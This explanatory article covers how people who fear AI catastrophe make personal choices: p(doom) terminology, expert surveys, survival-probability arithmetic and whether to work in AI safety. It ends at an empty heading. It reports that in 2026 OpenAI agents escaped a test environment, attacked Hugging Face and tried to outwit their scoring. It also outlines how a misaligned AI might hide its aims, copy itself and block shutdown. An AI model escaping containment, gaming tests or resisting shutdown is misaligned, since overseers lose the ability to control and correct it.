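# Personal Decisions Under AI Risk: Career, Savings, Family and Daily Life

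## Who takes AI risk seriously, and what they expect

Personal decisions under AI risk are ordinary choices, such as which job to take, how much to save and whether to have children, made by people who think advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity within their lifetime. For about twenty years, the people who thought so were mostly in a few small circles of researchers and online writers. In September 2026 the worry reached a mass audience, when researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that they shared it. People who hold this view disagree about how large the risk is, how soon a catastrophe might come and what would count as one.

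### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category would usually include a world in which billions of people live on but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can ever take that power back.

A person's p(doom) is their own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The number means little without a stated outcome and time span, and both get lost easily. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times changed this to "this decade" in the summary above *Is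 there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), which criticised the number for false precision, gave the deadline as 2030. Ten per cent by 2030 implies more than twice as much risk per year as ten per cent by 2036.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, as do opinions on whether any existing system meets them. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22% said AGI already existed and 4% said it was impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample was small and online, so the survey is useful mainly as a reminder to ask what a speaker means by AGI.

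A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. In conversation, people shorten it to a single year, usually the one by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. They call a timeline short when that year is less than about ten years away.

### The argument and the replies to it

The argument that AI could escape human control starts with how it is made. Companies train AI systems rather than writing out their goals, and training can leave a system pursuing something a little different from what its makers wanted. Researchers call such a system misaligned, and alignment is the effort to prevent this. A weak misaligned system would be a nuisance, but one far better than people at planning, hacking and science could hide its aims, copy itself to other computers and block attempts to shut it down, because it can't achieve its goals if nobody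 is running it. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people keep handing decisions over to AI. AI is also speeding up AI research, so its abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to check them. The result could be a permanent loss of control or mass death. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Sean Goedecke, who has spent his adult life on the fringes of the community that developed this argument, ranks an engineered pathogen as the most plausible route, followed by a nuclear war that AI provokes.

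The debate sharpened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The episode is good evidence for the early steps of the argument, about goals that go astray and containment that fails, but weak evidence for the last step. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

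Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the main sceptical reply in 2024 and reposted it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge of it, that no validated model or method produces their percentages, and that readers trust a guess more when it comes as a number. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They do not claim that the risk is zero or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a large expert forecasting panel. They add that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public.

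This last objection concerns governments. Someone choosing a savings rate doesn't have to justify the choice publicly, and can't wait for a validated model, because carrying on as before is also a bet on some probability. The rest of the criticism still applies to personal decisions. Nobody's estimates are precise enough to justify planning differently at 12% than at 8%.

Other sceptics question how AI would cause extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares making a lethal virus to building with Lego without the instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right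 and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, finds the insiders' warnings plausible but premature. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he also says that most of these insiders know very little about the fields from which the extinction would have to come.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing the virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence alone can get past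 slow trial and error in laboratories, factories and institutions. If it can, the dangerous period could come soon and be short. If it can't, people will probably have time to notice trouble and respond.

### The people who hold the view

The rationalist community is the oldest of these groups. It formed around online writing about clear reasoning, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and much of it on the forum LessWrong. By 2008, Yudkowsky was publishing papers on AI that could destroy all human life, and Goedecke dates the abbreviation p(doom) to around 2010. The community has a strong pessimistic wing. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told Scripps News that he considers literal extinction the most likely outcome.

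Effective altruists, who try to find and do what helps others most, came to AI risk through a different argument. If a catastrophe would cut off everyone's future, even a small reduction in its probability might do more good than most other good works. Many people in AI safety, meaning research, policy or advocacy that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, entered the field through this movement. They work in nonprofits, universities and AI companies.

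The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Some of their current and former staff give startling estimates of the risk, though the estimates measure different things. According to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put human extinction at about 50% without a time span, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts extinction at 10% or more, a number he finds absurdly high.

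Irving's and Nanda's estimates appeared in a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which had published 12 of its 22 recordings. Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a somewhat broader group of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company staff may see evidence others lack, or people who expect explosive growth may take jobs where they expect it to happen, but 25 interviews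 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Since September 2026 AI risk has also reached a wider public. The resignation post of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Hubinger's endorsement added to its impact. In the same week Paul Christiano, long the main proponent of the view that AI would take off slowly, joined OpenAI's board and wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Newcomers saw the percentages without the twenty years of argument behind them. Inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent, but to an outsider it sounds, in Axios' comparison, like Boeing's head of safety quoting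 the odds of a crash before takeoff. Many readers suspected a publicity stunt. Goedecke thinks the long written record rules that out, though Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers in an interview with Palisade that some suspicion was reasonable, since the company pays her.

### Two surveys

Two surveys, one of people in the AI risk community and one of AI researchers in general, give some idea of how common these views are, which prominent people's remarks do not.

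| | Summit on Existential Security | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | February 2026 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | 1,580 researchers who published at leading AI venues in 2023 |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline |
| Median | 25% | 10% |
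| Mean | 34% | 18% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% | 1% to 25% |
| Median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2033, for AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2042 for every task, 2098 for every occupation |

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Its organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, and the figures cover only those who agreed to make their answers public. Risk estimates in this like-minded group ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Some of that spread reflects different ideas of what counts as the risk. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he or she did not think necessarily bad. The question also did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every way of ending or subjugating humanity, although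 the comments suggest that most people had AI in mind. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

These answers are a good guide to what people who steer AI safety work believed in early 2026, which anyone thinking of joining them should know. They are weak evidence about the risk itself, because people who think AI is harmless, or that AGI is a century away, have little reason to attend such a meeting. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question about extinction or disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% when AI Impacts put nearly the same question to researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in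 the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and removed people it had invited by mistake. Among those who answered an extinction question, the median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

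This sample is far broader than the Summit's, and it is harder to dismiss as a group of people already worried about AI. But nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. Staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, since their employers publish less and less at those venues. The answers also predate nearly everything that alarmed people in 2026. Publishing good machine learning papers doesn't train people in forecasting, and the survey team warns that even experts may be inaccurate about something so unprecedented. The writer Richard Hanania concludes from the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% that outsiders, who can normally trust an expert consensus, don't have one to rely on here.

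The dates are even less reliable. The researchers' median estimate was 2042 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation would be automatable. The survey team cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 round. For a thirty-year-old, the expert date falls in mid-career or after death, depending on how the question is worded.

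A researcher's p(doom) also doesn't show what worries them most. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The AI Impacts respondents also disagreed about which pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster progress and 34% slower.

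Forecasts made by AI systems are lower than the survey estimates. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock takes part, has AI systems predict AI disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The comparison with the surveys is loose, because the forecasts don't count permanent disempowerment without mass death and their deadline is earlier. They still show that an informed person can hold an estimate well below the survey medians.

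### The same number, opposite choices

Hubinger still works at Anthropic, while Coxon, whose warning he endorsed, has left. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who shares the general worry, left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe, they could choose differently because they differ over what one person inside a company can change.

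A researcher's choice of job might slightly change the risk from AI, so the job's value depends on how much. Saving for a pension or having a child does not change the risk, so the probability only sets how much weight to give a future in which the pension is never paid out or the child does not grow up. How much that future should affect the decision depends on what the person would lose by being wrong in each direction, which may differ between a pension and a child. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may therefore save at different rates and disagree about parenthood without either being mistaken, and one person may reasonably treat the same 10% as decisive for a career and nearly irrelevant to a mortgage.

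## Turning a probability of catastrophe into a planning assumption

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10% or 50% still has to decide whether to take a mortgage or a job. They can turn their number into a planning assumption in six steps: estimate the arrival of AGI separately from its consequences, convert those estimates into chances of surviving to particular dates, list the possible futures, find the ones in which the choice matters, check which options they could undo, and decide beforehand what evidence would change the plan. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen before or after it.

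### Whether AGI comes, and how it goes

A p(doom) combines two guesses, the chance that AGI arrives by some date and the chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does. In *AI*, a post of practical advice for worried readers, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) asks them to make the two guesses separately and for themselves, whatever their friends believe.

Two people can have the same p(doom) and expect very different futures. Suppose Ana is sure that AGI will arrive within twenty years and gives it a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Ben thinks there is only a 25% chance that AGI arrives in that time, but an 80% chance of catastrophe if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 20%. By her estimates, Ana has an 80% chance of living in a world that has AGI and has avoided catastrophe, so she should think hard about what her profession will look like in it. By his, Ben has a 75% chance of reaching middle age in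 a world without AGI, so he can mostly plan as his parents did.

The first guess also depends on what counts as AGI. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay for general readers, separates four milestones that people often confuse: AI that does many office tasks while people correct it, AI that runs long tasks with little oversight, AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that replaces most mental work across the economy at an acceptable cost. An accountant worried about her job should consider the first and last milestones. The argument for catastrophe depends more on the third, AI that speeds up AI research.

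The plan needs a range of dates. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, has a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world but can't rule it out within nine months, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ord adds that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick whichever date suits them. A commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* gives much earlier dates for the full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Three or four dates with a probability for each are enough for the next step.

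### Survival to the dates that matter

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The survival probability is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. If the hazard rate stays constant, a total risk P over T years converts as follows:

- hazard rate per year = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)
- survival probability over t years = (1 − P)^(t/T)

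The table applies this to three estimates, counting from 2026, and compares them with the ordinary mortality of a 30-year-old American. The mortality figures are rounded from recent official US life tables.

| | Chance per year | Survival over 10 years | Survival over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% risk by 2100 | 0.4% | 96% | 89% |
| 10% risk within ten years | 1.0% | 90% | 73% |
| 50% risk within ten years | 6.7% | 50% | 12.5% |
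| Ordinary mortality from age 30 | 0.15% at 30, about 1% by 60 | 98% | 90% |

(A rate that compounds continuously, as in many actuarial formulas, would be 6.9% a year for the 50% estimate. The survival figures are the same.)

The 25% figure matches the median answer at the Summit on Existential Security. Over thirty years it adds a risk about as large as the ordinary risk of dying before 60, which most people accept without changing their plans. Together, the two risks leave about an 80% chance of reaching 60. Fortune (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% within a decade. If that rate held for three decades, the added risk would be more than twice the ordinary one. At 50% within ten years, ordinary mortality hardly matters by comparison. The AI Impacts median of 10% can't go in the table because that question had no deadline.

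The comparison with ordinary mortality is misleading for some financial decisions. Life insurance and a will can help the spouse and children of someone who dies at 50 in the usual way, but they are no use against extinction, which would leave no beneficiaries.

A constant rate also describes this danger poorly, because the risk is probably concentrated around the arrival of AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038, 80% by 2056 and 90% by 2100, and thinks there is a 25% chance that its arrival would lead to catastrophe soon afterwards. Their estimated risk of catastrophe is 12.5% by 2038, 20% by 2056 and 22.5% by 2100. A constant rate fitted to the 2100 figure would give a risk of only about 10% by 2056, half this person's estimate.

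For people with very short timelines, the error is in the opposite direction. Someone might put the risk at 50% within ten years because they are sure that AGI will arrive by then and think catastrophe is as likely as not. The formula gives them a 12.5% chance of surviving thirty years because it applies the same 50% risk to each decade. Their chance is still about 50% if the danger passes once AGI has arrived safely, but the lower figure is closer if each new generation of AI brings a fresh risk. Anyone with a high short-term estimate should decide which they believe, since it changes the answer by a factor of four.

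A survival probability also treats every catastrophe as death, but a disempowered person may still need a home, friends and perhaps money. *Varieties of Doom* separates p(doom) into seven layers that differ morally, the outermost being a feeling that the social world is ending. Someone whose 25% probability of catastrophe consists of 10% extinction and 15% disempowerment should therefore use 10% when estimating whether they will be alive on a given date. For personal planning, the other 15% belongs with the futures in which people survive but the economy has changed.

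### Three futures, and where the choice matters

For personal planning it is enough to distinguish three futures. In a catastrophe, people die or lose everything that a plan was meant to secure. In a transformed future, people survive, but AI has changed the economy so much that jobs and money work differently. In a normal future, AI changes work and products, but ordinary life plans still make sense. Mowshowitz's 2023 picture of the normal future, with powerful chatbots, better search and AI art, already looks modest. Progress could still stall for the reasons he gives, such as a shortage of training data or regulation that keeps AI out of much of the economy, though he thinks decades without important change are unlikely.

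It then helps to ask how much a choice would change the person's life in each future. In *Personal AI Planning*, jefftk (2024), a blogger who works on detecting pathogens, expected serious changes from AI within two to five years. He took that into account at work but mostly ignored it in his private life. He was saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead and raising his children for "the world of the recent past". He reasoned that very capable AI would probably make things either very good or very bad, and that his savings and parenting would make little difference if everyone ended up rich or dead. His private choices would matter most if AI turned out to be no bigger than the internet, so he planned for that.

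Planning for a normal future is sound as far as the catastrophe is concerned. If two options lead to the same outcome in a catastrophe, it doesn't affect the choice between them, except through what the person enjoys or suffers in the years before. So even someone who thinks a normal future is unlikely may be right to give it most of the weight.

jefftk's "rich or dead" is weakest on the transformed future, where it leaves out people who live through a long transition before the gains reach them. Mowshowitz agrees that in some such worlds nobody would need to have prepared, but thinks that in others it would be very important to start with capital. The disagreement comes down to how widely people share the gains and how long that takes. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites the economic historian Robert Allen on the early Industrial Revolution in England, when output per worker rose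 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose only 12%. One historical case can't settle how AI would go, but sixty years is longer than most careers, and what people owned at the start would have mattered a great deal to anyone living through them.

He bought his solar panels based on historical returns and electricity prices, and now thinks this may have been a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panels cost $20,000 and save $2,000 a year for 25 years, or $50,000 in all. Each year's saving only counts if neither a catastrophe nor nearly free electricity has happened by then. If the combined chance of those is 0.4% a year, the expected saving is about $47,600. At 6.7% a year it is about $23,000, which is still more than the panels cost.

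The panels lose money on average only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 8% a year, or 57% per decade. If the $20,000 could earn 3% a year elsewhere, the threshold falls to about 5% a year, or 42% per decade. The panels are worth buying whether the risk is 5% or 25% per decade, so a buyer doesn't need to decide between those figures. Working out the break-even point is usually easier than improving the risk estimate, and it shows whether doing so is worth the trouble.

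### Choices that can be undone

The panels bother jefftk because they tie up his money. If he had kept it invested, he could have spent it on whatever turned out to matter. For the same reason, he says he might prefer renting if he didn't already own a home. When a person expects to learn a lot soon, a reversible option is worth more than its average return suggests. For example, a career is easier to return to after a leave of absence than after an angry resignation, and a rented flat in a new city is easier to leave than a house bought there.

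People often misjudge which choices they can reverse. Americans can empty a retirement account early, which Mowshowitz says costs 10% plus tax and takes about a week. A commenter in the discussion *No one in my org puts money in their pension* notes that savers with one common type of account can often withdraw their contributions untaxed. But waiting is sometimes irreversible. A couple who put off having a child until the future is clearer may find that they are no longer able to have one.

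The last check before an irreversible step is to compare the consequences of being wrong either way. A person who spends their savings because they expect a catastrophe by 2035 has less to live on every month from then on if it doesn't happen. If someone ignores the risk and the catastrophe does happen, they lose the chance to do things they would otherwise have done sooner.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

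People who have built their lives around a forecast are good at explaining away evidence against it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicts that some believers will respond to a slowdown by interpreting events in whatever way leaves them correct, for instance by saying that AI stayed on its predicted course until safety measures held it back. Its example of the alternative is the prediction of full autonomy for Tesla's cars, which has been about a year away every year since around 2018.

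*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes something like a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. It sets a date 31 months ahead, in 2028, when people should pause and reconsider if the situation still seems dire in the same steadily worsening way. A date alone is a rather blunt test, since the situation could feel dire whether progress is slow or fast. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* lists observations to look for over 18 to 24 months that would move its forecast of AGI earlier or later. For example, the forecast would move earlier if a model completed a software project of several weeks in unfamiliar code with people correcting fewer than 5% of the steps. It would move later if agents' performance on real tasks stayed flat for a year or more at several companies.

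A personal plan should include both kinds of test, along with a note of what the person would do in each case. The tests should also cover the second guess, about how AGI goes. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* explains that its writer had thought extinction or a serious loss of control unlikely, partly because politicians and the public would react in time. After the attack on Hugging Face, the writer saw society mostly failing to wake up to the risk, which is a reasonable thing to update on. If the writer had recorded beforehand what a sufficient reaction would look like and how long it might take, it would be easier to tell whether their judgement had changed or they were just frightened by that week's events.

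### Treating likely as certain, and planning for one date

Mowshowitz writes that employees of the RAND Corporation, which helped plan American nuclear strategy, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He gives no source, but adds that the view may not have been so crazy given the close calls of the Cold War. Their survival doesn't prove their estimate wrong, but a plan that worked only if catastrophe came was a bad one even if catastrophe was fairly likely. If the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 50%, a 35-year-old has an even chance of reaching 45 and living with the debts, qualifications and friendships left from that decade.

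A reader of Ozy made the same point in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, saying that certainty would remove the worry about finding another paid job, but without it the worry stays. Mowshowitz thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, perhaps a month, and then goes sour, and that even the shortest serious timelines are long enough for people to face the consequences. A person who believes in a 30% risk should behave, most of the time, like someone with a 70% chance of a future, so critics make the opposite mistake when they say, as they sometimes do, that anyone who still pays into a pension can't really believe in the danger.

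Planning for a single year is a subtler version of the same error. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, and many readers took the title as the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, later said that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it came out, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an author of the scenario said that he had thought the timeline was that short, but now put the 50% point at the end of 2028. By these estimates, a reader who had arranged to run out of money at the end of 2027 would probably have run out too early.

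Planning around the median date instead of the earliest one is still risky. With Ord's median of 2038, savings that last exactly until 2038 have a 50% chance of running out before AGI arrives, and a career whose rewards come only after 2038 has a 50% chance of being overtaken by AGI before then. A plan needs to be tolerable whether AGI arrives early or late, even if it is ideal in neither case. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues for giving short timelines extra weight, because they are riskier and because work aimed at them has more effect. That is a reason for people trying to change the outcome to plan around earlier dates, but not for someone choosing a mortgage.

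### Borrowed beliefs

Before 2023, some people had already made drastic personal choices because they expected doom soon. Mowshowitz describes one such episode, part of which he witnessed, involving Cate Hall, a former lawyer and professional poker player, and others. He writes that Hall readily admits the beliefs made little physical sense, and he defends her for saying publicly that she had been very wrong, even though doing so had some downsides for her. Astrid Wilde reported dozens of similar cases. Mowshowitz attributes the episode to a local information cascade, in which people take one another's confidence as evidence and so become more confident together. He asks his readers to consider whether it is happening again.

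The evidence for the episode is thin. The count of dozens comes from one person and leaves out everybody who held the same belief and went on with their lives, so it can't show how often such a belief leads to ruinous choices. The mechanism is easier to document. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon (2018) described going in two years from expecting AGI in 25 to 100 years to thinking ten years was plausible. Raemon admitted that "a somewhat embarrassing chunk" of this change came from what smart, respected people seemed to think, and that there was a decent chance those people were caught in a runaway cascade.

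The same post includes advice from Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He told people with three years of living costs saved to quit their jobs, study AI full-time and work out how to help. Raemon found this extreme and said the study might take six months to two years. Raemon also added conditions: the person had to have comfortable savings, be able to direct their own work and have no comparably important plans under way. Quitting under those conditions is a bold choice that most people could recover from, but quitting without them, on someone else's forecast, looks much more like the choices Hall came to regret.

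A forecast that spreads through a cascade can still be right. Raemon's forecast of ten to twenty years covers 2028 to 2038, and 2038 is Ord's current median. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), which was not part of the cascade, argued that if AGI were ten years away, ground-breaking progress should be constant, and that nothing comparable had followed AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This was a fair test, and in 2018 it counted against short timelines. Ground-breaking progress has looked much closer to constant in 2025 and 2026.

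People caught in a cascade overestimate how many independent opinions they have heard. Ten friends who read the same forecast and talk to each other every week perhaps hold only two independent opinions between them. The people who write at length about short timelines are also a selected group. In the forum discussion of *Thoughts on short timelines*, a commenter notes that somebody who thought about the question for twenty hours, found it unimportant and moved on would probably never have written anything. Sceptical circles have the same problem. According to a comment in the thread *First post of @Helen Toner*, a room of leading computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes". Someone who had worked only with those physicists would have found long timelines just as obvious as Raemon's friends found short ones.

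### Whether to use the estimates at all

There is a reasonable argument that probabilities this uncertain should have little effect on a life plan. Apocalyptic moods spread easily, and Mowshowitz himself mentions the religious groups that set dates for Judgment Day and often made poor decisions as a result. Technological forecasts also have a poor record. Open Philanthropy (2016), a large funder of AI safety work, found signs of widespread over-optimism among the first AI researchers, most of whom expected to work out how people think in a matter of years. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years out are almost useless for policy, and that any estimate should start from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero.

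On this view, a sensible person sharply reduces an elaborate estimate, perhaps from 10% to 2%. A 2% risk by 2100 lowers the chance of surviving the next thirty years by less than one percentage point. Parents, commuters and climbers take risks of that size without reorganizing their lives, and someone whose considered estimate is 2% can do the same.

Dividing the chance of catastrophe by five to get 2% is hard to justify, because it moves all of the removed probability into a future in which life goes on, usually a normal one. The doubts about complicated forecasts apply just as well to the forecast that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty. The historical rate of catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to look it up would find zero. Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews worried in print that effective altruists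 were being distracted from the world's poorest people by a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

Declining to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the problem either. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects to people who say they are "not convinced" and then act as if the risk were zero until somebody proves otherwise. The objection is correct, but people who use it tend to think it establishes more than it does. It shows that everyone acts on some probability, but not whether that probability is high enough to change anything.

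For most household decisions, a person can settle that by comparing the estimates with the break-even point. For the solar panels it was around 42% per decade, far above both the sceptic's 2% and Hubinger's 10%, so both would buy the panels despite disagreeing about AI. The estimate matters when the break-even point falls within the range a person finds believable.

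## Whether to work on reducing the risk, and in what role

A job in AI safety might slightly lower the risk from AI, so choosing a career raises a moral question that most household decisions don't. Someone who takes the risk seriously has to work out whether they have a duty to change careers, how much they would contribute, which kind of work suits them and how soon to move.

### Whether there is a duty to change career

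The best-known argument for such a duty comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. His example was a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and would only get their clothes muddy. Applied to AI, the argument is that extinction would kill about eight billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Few people work on the problem, so an additional person should make more difference there than in a crowded field such as cancer research.

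80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that advises on careers that do good, narrowed its focus to AI on similar grounds. It judged that most of the best ways to do good through a career now involve helping the world through the arrival of AGI. In a 2026 book setting out the revised advice, its cofounder Benjamin Todd recommends work on keeping control of AI systems and on stopping a few people from using AI to seize extreme power, though he also makes a case for work on pandemics and several newer problems. The advice is for readers who already want to do a lot of good, so it doesn't show that anyone else is obliged to follow it.

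The main objection to a duty to work on reducing AI risk is that it demands too much. Rescuing a drowning child is soon over, but a career lasts decades, and the same reasoning would also apply to how people spend their evenings and savings and which city they live in. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can be expected to drop the projects and attachments that make up their life whenever a calculation shows they could do more good another way. Most people accept that they owe strangers some help but think they may spend most of their lives on other things.

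This objection is strongest for people who would have to give up the most. A computer science student who already likes the subject gives up little by working on AI safety, so she can't easily call the demand excessive. A nurse with two children would have to retrain for a small chance of a post. She can fairly say that she would be giving up something important without knowing that it would help anyone, since nobody knows that AI safety work will succeed, whereas Singer's passer-by knows that wading in will save the child.

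Whether anyone can reduce the risk matters more to this decision than how large the risk is. Even at a sceptic's 2%, the expected loss is 160 million lives. Someone who puts p(doom) at 95% because they think no safety work will succeed has less reason to change career than someone who puts it at 5% and thinks good work could halve it.

### What one more person adds

A tally of organisations in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time posts in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 were technical and 500 were in policy, advocacy and similar work. The tally missed many academics who do safety research without calling it that, and it overcounted some institutes that mostly study other things. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on safety at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff. She put roughly 200 of them at OpenAI,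 where the tally had 25. The two counts clearly use different definitions, but by either count the field is tiny for a problem that its members consider the most important in the world.

A small field doesn't by itself make an extra person valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average of 4,000 people work on AI safety over the next ten years and lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In expectation, that saves 80 million lives for 40,000 years of work, or 2,000 lives per year of work. The next person will achieve less than the average, because other people are already doing the most useful tasks. If they achieve a tenth as much, they save 200 lives a year. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone nine-tenths as good, the new person's contribution falls to 20 lives a year.

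For comparison, someone who gives $10,000 a year to one of the best malaria charities saves perhaps two lives. On these assumptions, the career does more good if the whole field lowers the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who readily believes the field will do that has a strong case for moving, and someone who doubts it should probably give to the malaria charity. The work could also do harm, for example if safety research mainly helps companies sell more powerful models sooner, and much of the dispute about jobs at frontier AI companies is about this possibility.

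The estimate depends most on the allowance for the person the employer would otherwise have hired, which varies a lot between jobs. In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, that the field has plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people, even when there is money to hire more. A junior who takes a post may therefore displace someone almost as good, while a senior person who joins can make room for several juniors. The estimate would be much higher than 20 lives for an experienced research manager, and perhaps lower for a new graduate.

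### Which role fits

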